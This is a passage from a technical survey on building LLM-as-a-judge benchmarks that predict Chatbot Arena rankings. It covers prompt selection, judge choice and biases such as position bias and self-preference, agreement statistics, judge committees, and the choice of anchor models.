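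The paper's figures don't support Lee's other conclusion, that MT-Bench produces clearer wins. In the median pair, the preferred model won 82 percent of the decided votes on Arena and 78.5 percent on MT-Bench. Near-ties made up 6 of 34 pairs on Arena and 3 of 15 on MT-Bench. With so few pairs, Arena and MT-Bench could easily produce equally clear wins, so these figures are not good evidence that writing prompts by hand makes models easier to rank.

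Another approach is to decide in advance which subjects to cover. In *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, a team at the chip company SambaNova gathered prompts from public datasets in finance, law, medicine, mathematics, coding and several languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Hungarian. They labelled a small seed set by hand, then used an embedding model to find the 40 labelled prompts most similar to each remaining prompt. They categorised each prompt based on those neighbours, or put it in a general category if the neighbours disagreed too much. The team then sampled about 100 prompts per category, read through them to remove nonsense, and added prompts to categories that had become too small. This produced 1,573 prompts in 14 categories.

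On ten models, this set's agreement with Arena's ranking was about nine points higher than Arena-Hard's 75.5 percent. Broader coverage may have helped, but the comparison can't establish it. The SambaNova set is three times as large, and it used GPT-4o as both judge and opponent, where Arena-Hard used older models. The difference also amounts to only three or four pairs of models out of 45. (The paper's most striking claim, a Spearman correlation of 0.915 against 0.187 for Arena-Hard, is best ignored. Arena-Hard's agreement and separability in the same table imply that it reversed at most ten of the 45 pairs, and ten reversals cannot produce a correlation that low.)

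Categories let a developer see where a model is weak, but results for a single category are less precise. Separability by win rate was 84.4 percent for the whole set, but between 68.9 percent (medicine) and 77.8 percent (Slovenian and general) for single categories, each of which has only about a hundred prompts. Adding new languages also introduced a new kind of error, in which the judge sometimes rated a detailed answer in English above a short one in Hungarian even when the prompt had asked for Hungarian. The team had to add an instruction against this.

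### Real requests with checklists

WildBench aims to be difficult while keeping the natural mix of tasks. Lin and colleagues started from a million WildChat conversations. They dropped very short and very long requests, conversations of more than five turns, non-English and toxic text, and near-duplicates, and kept only the last conversation from each device so that no single user would dominate. Three models then rated each task's difficulty. The team removed a task only if all three rated it easy or very easy, a much gentler filter than BenchBuilder's. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks, keeping the shares of coding, writing, planning and other categories close to WildChat's. Human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

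Unlike Arena-Hard, WildBench includes up to four earlier turns of conversation. These turns are fixed text from the original chat, so every model continues from the same point. MT-Bench instead asks its second question after the model's own first answer, so a poor first answer can spoil the second.

Each WildBench task also has a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay reaches the 1,200 words the user asked for. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklists, people reviewed them, and the judge works through them before giving its verdict. In a test with and without them, the checklists raised the correlation between WildBench's marks and Arena's ratings from 0.905 to 0.925. (This is Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of the ranks.)

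Lin and colleagues compared the benchmarks on 14 models, using Arena's ratings for hard English prompts from May 2024. Kendall's tau with those ratings was 0.912 for WildBench's pairwise score and 0.890 for Arena-Hard. Of the 91 pairs of models, WildBench reversed four and Arena-Hard five. The two benchmarks therefore predicted the ranking for hard prompts about equally well, even though WildBench's users came from outside Arena and its mix of tasks is quite unlike Arena-Hard's.

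The mix of tasks can matter a great deal for a particular model. A version of Llama 3 8B trained with SimPO, a method that uses preference data, beat the larger Llama 3 70B on AlpacaEval by 44.7 percent to 34.4, but the larger model was ahead on WildBench. Lin and colleagues' breakdown by task shows the small model roughly level on information-seeking and creative tasks but generally behind. They attribute this difference to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks, along with its judging instructions. Their table has no Arena rating for the small model, so we don't know which ranking Arena voters would have agreed with.

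### Prompts on which two models reliably differ

All these methods choose prompts based on the text of the prompts. *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) looked at the answers instead. Models usually write with some randomness, so the same prompt gets a different answer each time. If two models' answers are hard to tell apart, or if each model's own answers vary a lot, the winner may depend on which pair of answers a voter happens to see.

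Their measure takes five answers from each model and computes how similar the texts are. Let $S_{AA}$ be the average similarity among model A's own answers, $S_{BB}$ the same for model B, and $S_{AB}$ the average similarity between an answer from A and one from B. The separability of prompt $x$ for this pair of models is

$$\delta_{AB}(x) = \max(S_{AA}, S_{BB}) - S_{AB}$$

If the similarity among A's answers is 0.8, among B's answers 0.6, and between the two models' answers 0.5, the value is 0.3. This value describes one prompt and two models, unlike the separability of a whole benchmark. Calculating it doesn't require votes or a judge.

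Ghosh and colleagues tested it on summaries of news articles and chat dialogues. Thirty paid raters each saw five pairs of summaries of the same text, all written by the same two models. When the value was below 0.2, most raters favoured one model in some pairs and the other model in others. At around 0.4, fewer than half did. Three judge models from AlpacaEval showed much the same pattern, except when they compared GPT-3.5 with an older model, FLAN-T5. They chose GPT-3.5 every time, even on texts where the summaries were similar and people sometimes preferred FLAN-T5. Two of the three judges were GPT models, and Ghosh and colleagues suspect that these favoured their own model family.

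The method has clear limits as a way to build a benchmark. A high value means that the texts differ, but people may not care about the difference. For example, two models that always format their answers differently could score high on every prompt. The value is also specific to one pair of models, so the selected prompts may not distinguish models released later. Ghosh and colleagues warn that keeping only the high-scoring prompts could bias a test set. They suggest instead giving those prompts more weight, or sampling from every range of values.

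### When a less typical sample predicts better

Two different errors can spoil a prediction, and selecting prompts reduces one while increasing the other. Let $h(x)$ be the chance that a voter prefers model A's answer to model B's on prompt $x$, and $j(x)$ the chance that the judge does. Arena averages $h$ over its users' prompts, $P$. The benchmark averages $j$ over its own prompts, $Q$. Leaving aside chance and the use of a fixed opponent, the difference is

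$$\mathbb{E}_Q[j] - \mathbb{E}_P[h] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[h] - \mathbb{E}_P[h]}_{\text{prompt mismatch}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[j - h]}_{\text{judge error}}$$

A random sample of Arena's prompts matches the full set on average, but it does not reduce the judge's error on ordinary prompts. The two answers to an ordinary prompt are often about equally good, so voters split almost evenly, and a slight judge bias, such as one towards longer answers, can decide which model ranks higher.

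Suppose a fifth of an arena's prompts are hard, which is close to the share that scored 6 or more in Li and colleagues' count. The table gives invented percentages of battles that model A wins.

| | Hard prompts (20%) | Other prompts (80%) | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, voters | 65% | 51% | 53.8% |
| A against B, judge | 65% | 46% | 49.8% |
| A against C, voters | 60% | 42% | 45.6% |

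The judge is biased five points towards B on the other prompts. With a random sample, it would wrongly put B very slightly ahead, and a larger sample would only make that result more certain. With hard prompts alone, it puts A ahead, as the voters do. A's lead is exaggerated on the hard set (65 percent corresponds to 108 Elo points, 53.8 percent to 26), but a 15-point margin is easy to detect with 500 prompts, unlike a 4-point margin.

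Model C is pleasant to talk to but weaker than A at technical work. Voters prefer C overall but prefer A on hard prompts. A benchmark with only hard prompts would therefore rank the two wrongly, even with a perfect judge and however many prompts it used.

A selected set therefore predicts well when models keep roughly the same order on hard and ordinary prompts, and when the judge is more reliable on the hard ones. The first condition mostly held for the 20 models of early 2024, which differed widely in strength, because a strong model tended to be better at everything. Even so, the mismatch between hard and ordinary prompts lowered agreement. When Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts instead of all English prompts, agreement rose from 90.9 to 98.6 percent, and the number of reversed pairs fell from 19 to 12.

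That loss is probably larger for models that are close in general ability but differ in character, and for users the tests left out. Li and colleagues' prompts and reference votes were all in English, so their figures can't be used to measure how much the missing languages matter. WildBench's test had the same restriction. Arena-Hard also lacks long conversations, which matters more now that Arena counts battles that begin in the middle of a chat.

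Adding the missing prompts is only a partial remedy, because the judge must also evaluate responses to them well. Arena-Hard v2.0 added 250 creative-writing prompts to 500 hard ones. But *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that on creative marketing tasks, judge models' rankings correlated only weakly with those of human panels, with a Spearman correlation typically of 0.35 or less. Adding prompts like these could therefore make a benchmark's predictions worse, even though it makes the prompts more like the arena's.

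A developer can limit both errors by scoring each kind of prompt separately, checking the judge against human votes within each kind, and weighting the results by how often arena users send such prompts. In the example, if the judge agreed with voters on A and C, A would score $0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 42 = 45.6$ percent, and C would correctly come out ahead. If the judge is unreliable on one kind of prompt, the developer can leave out that kind and state that the prediction covers only the rest. When two models rank in different orders on different kinds of prompt, a ranking from hard prompts alone is a poor guide to the overall leaderboard, even if its confidence intervals are narrow.

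## Choosing a judge model and checking it against human votes

Once the prompts are fixed, a benchmark needs a judge model to evaluate responses in place of human voters. A judge can miss many individual votes and still rank models well, so the judge that matches the most votes isn't necessarily the best choice. In one 2026 test, eight judges each matched fewer than half of the Arena votes they were given, counting ties, yet the rankings from seven of them had a Spearman's rho above 0.92 with the voters' ranking. A judge's mistakes distort the ranking more when they favor some models over others, and its agreement with individual votes barely shows whether they do.

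### The judge's task

A judge model receives the user's prompt, one or two answers, and instructions on how to assess them. In the early benchmarks, the judge picks a winner (AlpacaEval), rates two answers against each other on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle (Arena-Hard), or scores a single answer (MT-Bench). Li and colleagues chose Arena-Hard's five-point scale so that a heavy defeat would count against a model more than a narrow one, and they had the judge write its own solution to the prompt before giving its verdict.

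*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) combines these approaches. It runs all three benchmarks with a choice of judge models. By default, the judge reads both answers together and scores each from 0 to 10, so the gap between the scores also indicates how clear the win was.

Any judge comparing two answers can show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight open-weight models each judge about 25,000 battles from a public set of Arena votes on 55 models. The three judges they studied in detail for position bias all picked the first answer in 61 to 66 percent of cases, despite instructions not to let position affect the marks. Swapping the answers reversed the verdict in 30 to 36 percent of the battles that had a winner.

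The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every battle twice, with the answers swapped, which doubles the number of judge calls. Suppose a judge scores A ahead of B by $d$, and appearing first adds $b$ to an answer's score. A's lead is $d+b$ when it comes first and $d-b$ when it comes second, so the average is $d$ and the bias cancels. If the judge only names a winner, the two runs contradict each other whenever $d$ is smaller than $b$, and the builder has to record a tie, which loses the judge's preference in close battles.

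Swapping the presentation order is still worthwhile. When Kargi and Salinas fitted ratings to each order separately, the average rating error differed by only about 3 Elo points, but some of the strongest models moved by more than 100. A judge that often reverses its verdict can still rank models well after swapping. On French battles from ComparIA, the French government's arena, Qwen3-32B reversed its verdict in 46.8 percent of comparisons, but its ranking had a rho of 0.81 with the French voters' ranking, higher than five of the other six judges. Reversals counted as ties, so they probably removed many of the judge's verdicts without consistently helping any model.

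### Verdict formats compared

Gao, Liu and colleagues compared the formats directly in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, using the same 18 models and two prompt sets as in their test of prompts. The table gives Spearman's rho with Arena's ranking. For the first two formats, the judge compared every pair of models and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. For the third, they averaged each model's marks.

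| Prompts and judge | Picks a winner | Five-step verdict | Marks each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | 0.944 | 0.922 | 0.963 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.934 | 0.841 | 0.686 |
| Arena-Hard, Mixtral 8x7B | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.674 |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.911 | 0.818 | 0.849 |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.662 | 0.854 |
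| AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.901 | 0.503 | 0.560 |
| AlpacaEval, Mixtral 8x7B | 0.525 | 0.451 | 0.205 |

The five-step verdict did worse than picking a winner in 29 of the 32 direct comparisons in the study's main table, which include variants with a fixed opponent and with plain win rates. The exceptions are GPT-4 Turbo on Arena-Hard's prompts and two narrow cases with Mixtral. Gao and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to follow the more complex instructions. They also had to convert the five verdicts into wins and losses before fitting, so another way of counting "much better" might give different results. Still, a developer who copies Arena-Hard's format but uses a cheaper judge could lose a lot of accuracy.

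Marking each answer separately worked well with the two GPT-4 judges, especially on Arena-Hard's prompts, but poorly with the others. The weaker judges gave most answers nearly the same mark, which left little difference between the averages. Gao and colleagues tried turning the marks into wins by counting the higher-marked answer to each prompt as the winner. This raised rho from 0.560 to 0.884 with Llama on AlpacaEval's prompts but lowered it from 0.674 to 0.269 with Mixtral on Arena-Hard's, so it isn't a dependable fix.

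Scoring 18 models' answers individually takes 18 judgments per prompt, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 306. When Gao and colleagues gave both methods the same number of judgments, scoring was slightly better with strong judges, and pairwise comparison was considerably better with weak ones.

The choice of judge mattered more than the format. When all 12 judges picked winners on Arena-Hard's prompts, rho ranged from 0.944 for GPT-4o to 0.276 for an early Mistral 7B. Larger judges were not always better. Qwen 2.5 72B is slightly larger than Llama 3.1 70B, but on AlpacaEval's prompts its rho was 0.486, compared with 0.901 for Llama.

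### Agreement with single votes

Researchers usually measure agreement on single battles with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce. If the judge and the voters agree on a share $p_o$ of battles, and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance given how often each gives each verdict, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In Kargi and Salinas's test, the judge Qwen3.5-27B matched 47.3 percent of human votes. Chance would have produced about 31.5 percent, so kappa is $0.158/0.685$, or 0.23. That was the highest kappa among the eight judges, and the lowest was 0.15, for Llama 3.3 70B.

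Lushtaku and colleagues found even lower kappas on a newer set of Arena votes, using 2,000 English battles among the 20 models with the most battles. With their tuned instructions, seven judges, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash, had kappas between 0.11 and 0.17. The instructions made little difference, with Gemini 3.1 Flash scoring 0.17 on the tuned version and 0.16 on Arena-Hard's. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically for judging, did worst at 0.08. Judges that cost more weren't necessarily better. Gemma 4 31B tied for the best kappa at 25 cents per thousand judgments, while a Qwen judge costing $4.16 reached 0.15.

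These values are low, but people also agree poorly with each other. When the *JudgeArena* team judged 200 battles themselves, their kappa with the original voters was only 0.2. The paper says that its judge models do better, but every kappa in its table is lower. With 200 battles, a kappa near 0.2 is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the test doesn't establish whether the researchers or the judge models matched voters better. The low human agreement does suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the votes.

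Ties also lower kappa. In Kargi and Salinas's data, voters declared about 40 percent of battles a tie, while the judges' tie rates ranged from 13 to 47 percent. If a voter votes "tie" and the judge slightly prefers one response, the battle counts as a disagreement. When the voter and the judge both picked a winner, they agreed in 71.9 to 77.5 percent of battles, depending on the judge.

Agreement can also vary by language. Lushtaku and colleagues checked every language with at least 100 battles and found three in which a judge's agreement with voters was not clearly better than chance. Their software leaves those languages out by default.

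### Why weak agreement can be enough

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in a share $p$ of battles, leaving ties aside. The judge gives the same verdict as the voter, except that it reverses it with probability $e$, whichever model won. A wins with the judge when the voter chose A and the judge didn't reverse the vote, or when the voter chose B and the judge did:

$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)p + e$$

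Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as the judge reverses fewer than half the votes, $p'$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the judge's errors shrink A's lead but never reverse it. A higher $p$ also gives a higher $p'$, so a list of models compared with one opponent stays in the same order.

With $e = 0.25$, a 60 percent win rate becomes 55 percent. The lead is half as large, so it takes about four times as many battles to detect. About 92 human votes are enough for the 95 percent interval around an expected 60 percent win rate to exclude an even split, but an expected 55 percent win rate needs about 380 judgments. In general, the number of battles needed grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2e)^2$. The 72 to 78 percent agreement that Kargi and Salinas measured corresponds to a factor between three and five. The extra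 judgments are affordable because they cost much less than votes.

In this model, if there are no ties and each side wins about half the battles, chance agreement is one half and kappa equals $1-2e$, the fraction of every lead that the judge keeps. In Kargi and Salinas's results, the judge with 71.9 percent agreement had a kappa of 0.44 on battles with two clear verdicts, which closely matches this formula. That judge would keep about 44 percent of a lead.

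Real judges differ from voters by more than random error, though. Random reversals would shrink the gaps between models' ratings, but Kargi and Salinas found larger gaps when they built ratings from their judges' wins and losses than when they used human votes. One likely reason is noise in the human votes. Suppose most people would prefer A's answer on 70 percent of prompts, but an individual voter goes against the majority a quarter of the time. A then wins 60 percent of votes. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would give A 70 percent of wins, but would match only 75 percent of individual votes.

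This judge agrees with human votes as often as the judge that reverses a quarter of the votes at random, but it needs fewer battles than human voters do. With one vote per battle, we can't tell the two judges apart by their agreement. To do that, several people would have to vote on the same pair of answers.

### Errors that favour particular models

The reassuring result depends on the judge making the same share of errors whichever model won. Suppose instead that it reverses A's wins with probability $a$ and B's wins with probability $b$. Then

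$$p' = p(1-a) + (1-p)b$$

Suppose voters prefer A in 53 percent of battles, and the judge picks B in 28 percent of those ($a = 0.28$) and A in 22 percent of the rest ($b = 0.22$). The judge then picks A in $0.53 \times 0.72 + 0.47 \times 0.22$, or 48.5 percent, of all battles, so it ranks B first. It agrees with voters 74.8 percent of the time, almost the same as the 75 percent for a judge that errs equally often in both directions. To tie under this judge, A would need 56 percent of the human vote, a lead of about 42 Elo points. Leads near the top of Arena's Text leaderboard are often 15 points or less, so a small bias like this can decide the order there.

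Li and colleagues' 2024 comparison of judges on Arena-Hard shows signs of such errors.

| Judge | Agreement with confidence | Separability | Spearman's rho | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.9% | 87.4% | 93.2% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 82.1% | 95.2% | 0.064 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 83.7% | 77.0% | 0.170 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65.6% | 81.6% | 70.5% | 0.196 |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% | 0.065 |

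Claude 3 Opus separated slightly more pairs of models than Gemini 1.5 Pro but agreed with Arena far less. Its agreement is so much lower than its separability that it must have confidently put at least half a dozen pairs in the wrong order, whereas evenly spread errors would mainly have left more pairs undecided. Llama 3 70B has the same pattern.

A judge model might favour answers that it or a closely related model wrote, a bias called self-preference. Li and colleagues found that with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, OpenAI's models ranked slightly higher on average than they did with human voters, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower.

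Kargi and Salinas also measured self-preference, by comparing each judge's marks with the median of the other judges' marks for the same model. The advantage for models from the judge's own family, relative to other models, ranged from −0.07 to 0.29 points on the ten-point scale, depending on the judge. The upper figure is about half the typical gap between two strong models' marks in a battle, which was about 0.6 points. In the ratings, the family advantage was positive for every judge on the older set of Arena votes and for five of seven on a newer set. Self-preference is common but not universal, and it varies too much between judges for one fixed correction to remove it.

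Changing the judge can greatly change a model's score and rank. Kargi and Salinas report that Gemini 2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard was 79.0 percent with one judge and 49.1 percent with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. Treated as plain win rates, the two figures are about 236 Elo points apart. Their intervals were only ±2 and ±2.5 percentage points because they account for chance in the judgments but not for the choice of judge.

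According to Lushtaku and colleagues, the current Arena-Hard uses GPT-4.1 as its default judge, but its official leaderboard uses Gemini 2.5. If these judges produced the two figures, self-preference is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. GPT-4.1 might also have undervalued Gemini's answers. Only comparing both judges with human votes on the same answers could show which was further off.

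### Judges and people on data-science reports

Judge models and people can also disagree because they apply different criteria. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an arena where users submit their own datasets and compare two complete analyses, each with a report, charts and code. They collected 2,038 votes on 12 models, then had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro judge 500 of the same comparisons.

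The three judges agreed with the users in 66.2, 67.2 and 66.6 percent of cases, but their rankings of the 12 models had a Spearman's rho of only 0.455 to 0.643 with the users' ranking. If the judges' errors had been random, that rate of agreement should have produced a fairly good ranking, given enough battles.

Some of this is noise, because each model appears in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons, which leaves its human rating uncertain by roughly 75 Elo points either way. With 12 models, rho also has to exceed about 0.59 to be distinguishable from zero, so the differences between the three judges are not meaningful.

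The judges' choices also differed from the users' in consistent ways. Users chose the report with more figures in 69.7 percent of comparisons, while the judges did so in 56.7 percent on average. Users chose the report with more pages in 68.9 percent, and the judges in 57.6 percent. The judges more often chose analyses that involved more tool calls or produced more files. A model that makes good charts would therefore rank lower with these judges than with users, however many comparisons they judged.

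In 37 comparisons, all three judges judged one report to have better figures and the other to be more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68 to 78 percent of these cases, and the users chose it in 41 percent. Correctness here is the judges' own assessment, so the result doesn't prove that users preferred wrong analyses. Whether they did doesn't matter for predicting an arena ranking, because the target is what users choose, and a judge that is stricter about statistics than users are will predict their choices less well.

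These gaps may be larger or smaller in DSArena as a whole. Across all 2,038 votes, users chose the report with more pages only 50.4 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent in the judged sample. That difference is much too large to be chance if Sun and colleagues drew the 500 comparisons at random and measured pages the same way. The sample may have over-represented tasks where long, illustrated reports were useful.

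### Testing a judge on rankings

A judge's score on single battles is thus incomplete evidence of how well it will rank models. Gao and colleagues tested this with AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records people's preferences between answers and which model wrote each one. They ordered their judges first by how often each picked the answer people preferred, then by how well each judge's ranking of the models matched the human one. The two orders differed substantially, although the answers and votes were the same. The order based on model rankings was very similar to the one from the Arena tests, which used different prompts and models.

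*JuStRank*, a parallel 2024 study that Gao and colleagues cite, also evaluates how well judges rank whole systems and analyses how decisive and biased the judges are.

Among Kargi and Salinas's eight judges, Qwen3-32B had the second-lowest kappa but tied for the second-best ranking, with a rho of 0.968. It also had the highest agreement on battles where both it and the human voter named a winner, so its low kappa probably came mostly from ties. Across the eight judges, this agreement had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with ranking quality, compared with about 0.6 for kappa. With only eight judges, neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Frick and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy on single battles best predicted how well a judge worked for training models.

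Ranking tests need many models. Using 20 models, Lushtaku and colleagues measured a rho of 0.72 for Gemma 4 31B, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.91. Its kappa of 0.17 had a narrower interval, from 0.14 to 0.20. Agreement on individual battles can rule out a judge that is close to guessing, but choosing between two decent judges by their rho on 20 models is mostly luck.

The benchmark's developer can check for favouritism more directly by having the judge decide battles that people have already voted on, then subtracting each model's win rate with voters from its win rate with the judge. Random reversals in the judge's verdicts pull all win rates towards 50 percent, so strong models lose a little and weak ones gain. The judge favours a model if its difference is well above those of other models of similar strength. If a quarter of the verdicts differ from the votes and each model has 900 battles,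 the difference has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The check can therefore find large biases, but not those only big enough to reorder models with neighbouring ranks. Grouping models by their developer makes the check more sensitive to self-preference.

A judge model needs checking against human votes even if it gives the same marks every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mark 300 answers three times each. They gave identical marks all three times for 97.3 and 92.3 percent of the answers, respectively, but their marks correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters. A tiny GPT-2 model had written the answers, so these correlations are weak evidence of how well the judges would mark modern chatbots. The repetition result applies more widely, because averaging several runs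 cannot remove errors that a judge repeats exactly.

### Combining several judges

If judges from different developers make different errors, combining them should cancel some of the bias. Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which reduced the advantage of OpenAI's models. The pair also did slightly better than the better single judge on each measure, with agreement rising from 90.9 to 91.5 percent and rho from 95.2 to 96.5. The difference between a good and a bad single judge was far larger.

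Kargi and Salinas tried a committee of all eight judges on 18,158 battles. Taking the most common verdict in each battle gave a rho of 0.958, compared with an average of 0.936 for the individual judges, though the intervals around these values overlap widely. The committee's rating error was worse, at 56 Elo points against 48, probably because majority voting exaggerates the gaps between models even more than single judges do. Averaging win probabilities based on the judges' marks gave the best result, with a rho of 0.963 and an error of 16 points. But one judge, Gemma 4 26B, had reached a rho of 0.976 by itself on a larger set of battles. A committee may therefore be no better than a well-chosen single judge, at eight times the cost.

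Equal votes also let a poor judge count as much as a good one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate each judge's reliability along with the models' strengths. They add a factor $\gamma_k$ for judge $k$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ picks A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

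A judge with $\gamma_k$ near zero chooses almost at random, while one with a high value usually favors the stronger model even when the difference in strength is small. The calculation needs no human votes. It finds the strengths and factors that make all the judges' verdicts most probable, so a judge gets a high factor if its verdicts fit the panel's overall ranking.

This kind of unreliability differs from random reversals. Suppose model A leads by 400 Elo points and a judge with a factor of 1 picks it in 91 percent of battles. A judge with a factor of 0.5 picks it in 76 percent, and one that randomly reverses a quarter of its verdicts picks it in 70 percent. As the lead grows, the judge with a factor of 0.5 approaches 100 percent, while the one that reverses verdicts never passes 75. Xu and colleagues argue that language models are more like the former, because they rarely reverse an obvious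 result and differ mainly in how well they detect small differences.

On 20 models from Chatbot Arena's first year, with ten judges, the weights raised rho with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. GPT-4 moved from third to first, matching its place in the human ranking, but its estimated strength was almost identical to that of Claude-v1 in second. In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, the weights raised rho from 0.832 to 0.921. That test used the researchers' own weighted ranking from the full set of judges as the reference, so the gain shows that the method recovers its own result from less data, not that it agrees more closely with people.

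Because $\gamma_k$ is positive, it can make a judge's preferences weaker or stronger but can't represent a judge that favours models from its own family. The method also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If most of the panel shares a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the method treats that bias as quality and gives the most weight to the judges with the strongest bias. Using judges from several developers reduces the risk that the judges favour the same model family, but only human votes can reveal a bias that the whole panel shares.

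## Choosing opponents and the number of comparisons

Most benchmarks that compare answers in pairs compare every candidate with the same model, called the anchor. This takes far fewer judgments than comparing every pair of models, and with a strong judge it usually loses little accuracy. But a bad anchor can harm the ranking about as much as a bad judge, and in the largest test so far the strongest model was the worst anchor.

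### The cost of comparing every pair

With $M$ models there are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of models. For 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, comparing all 231 pairs takes 173,250 judgments per judge. Comparing one of the 22, the anchor, with each of the others takes 15,750. Adding a 23rd model takes another 16,500 judgments with all pairs, but 750 with an anchor. Judging every comparison in both orders doubles these judgment counts.

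Gao and colleagues tested how this saving affects accuracy. They compared the rankings produced by judging every pair of models on Arena-Hard's prompts with those produced by judging each model only against a March 2023 version of GPT-4. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, using the single opponent lowered Spearman's rho with Arena's ranking only from 0.938 to 0.928. With GPT-4o, rho rose slightly, from 0.944 to 0.953. Rho fell much more with some weaker judges, from 0.841 to 0.721 with Qwen 2.5 72B and from 0.810 to 0.715 with GPT-4o mini. A single opponent is therefore usually enough with a strong judge, but a developer using a weaker judge may need several.

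### When preferences are not transitive

Ranking models by their results against an anchor assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A should beat B. When both models beat the anchor, the ranking needs a stronger assumption about the size of the wins. For example, if A wins 70 percent of its comparisons with the anchor and B wins 60 percent, then under the Bradley-Terry model A should beat B about 61 percent of the time. The benchmark doesn't test this because it never compares A with B directly. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model doesn't help, since with a single opponent the fit only converts each win rate into a rating.

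LLM judges sometimes violate transitivity on individual prompts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo compare sets of three models on AlpacaEval's instructions and counted how often its preferences were inconsistent, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. This happened on 4.0 percent of instructions for three models of very different strength and 8.5 percent for three similar ones. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the figure was 21 to 23 percent whichever models it compared. That is hardly more consistent than tossing a coin for each comparison, which would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

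The average violation rate can be low even when many prompts are affected. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar tested judges on SummEval, a collection of article summaries. The average violation rates were between 0.8 and 4.1 percent, yet 33 to 67 percent of the documents had at least one cycle. This is possible because each document has many possible sets of three summaries.

Ties can be inconsistent too. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues describe judges that call A equal to B and B equal to C but still pick a winner between A and C. Even a good judge can do this if the differences between A and B and between B and C are each too small to notice but add up to a noticeable difference between A and C.

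Most of these inconsistencies disappear when the benchmark averages over hundreds of prompts. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of 20 models when GPT-4 Turbo judged each comparison in both orders. The rankings still changed with the anchor, which can happen without any cycle. Suppose A beats model X in 60 percent of comparisons and model Y in 52 percent, while B beats X in 55 percent and Y in 58 percent. A then ranks above B if X is the anchor, but below B if Y is.

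Comparing all pairs of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model reduces this dependence on one opponent. In the same study, this raised Kendall's tau with Arena's style-controlled ranking from 82.1 to 86.3 percent. For 20 models, that means 13 reversed pairs instead of 17, a small improvement that required 190 pairings.

Some of this problem would remain even if the judge agreed perfectly with human voters. If people's preferences aren't fully transitive, win rates against one anchor can rank models differently from arena ratings, which reflect results against the whole field of models.

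### Strong and weak anchors

The most thorough test of anchors is *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. They used 22 models that had both answers to Arena-Hard v2.0 and a rating on Arena's Text leaderboard. Five open-weight judges compared every pair of models on all 750 prompts, making 866,250 judgments in total. From these, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reconstructed the ranking that each judge would have produced with each model as the anchor. They compared each of these rankings with the same judge's all-pairs ranking and with Arena's ranking of 11 September 2025.

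With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best anchor for reproducing the all-pairs ranking was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a tau of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest model, at 0.818. The ranking based on Gemma 3 27B ordered 5 of the 231 model pairs differently from the full comparison, and the ranking based on o3 ordered 21 differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted tau against each anchor's own rank and found an upside-down U, with the strongest and weakest models at the low ends.

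The next table shows agreement with Arena instead, as Kendall's tau. All-pairs rankings themselves matched Arena only moderately on these models.

| Judge | All pairs | Average over 22 anchors | Best anchor | o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B A22B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
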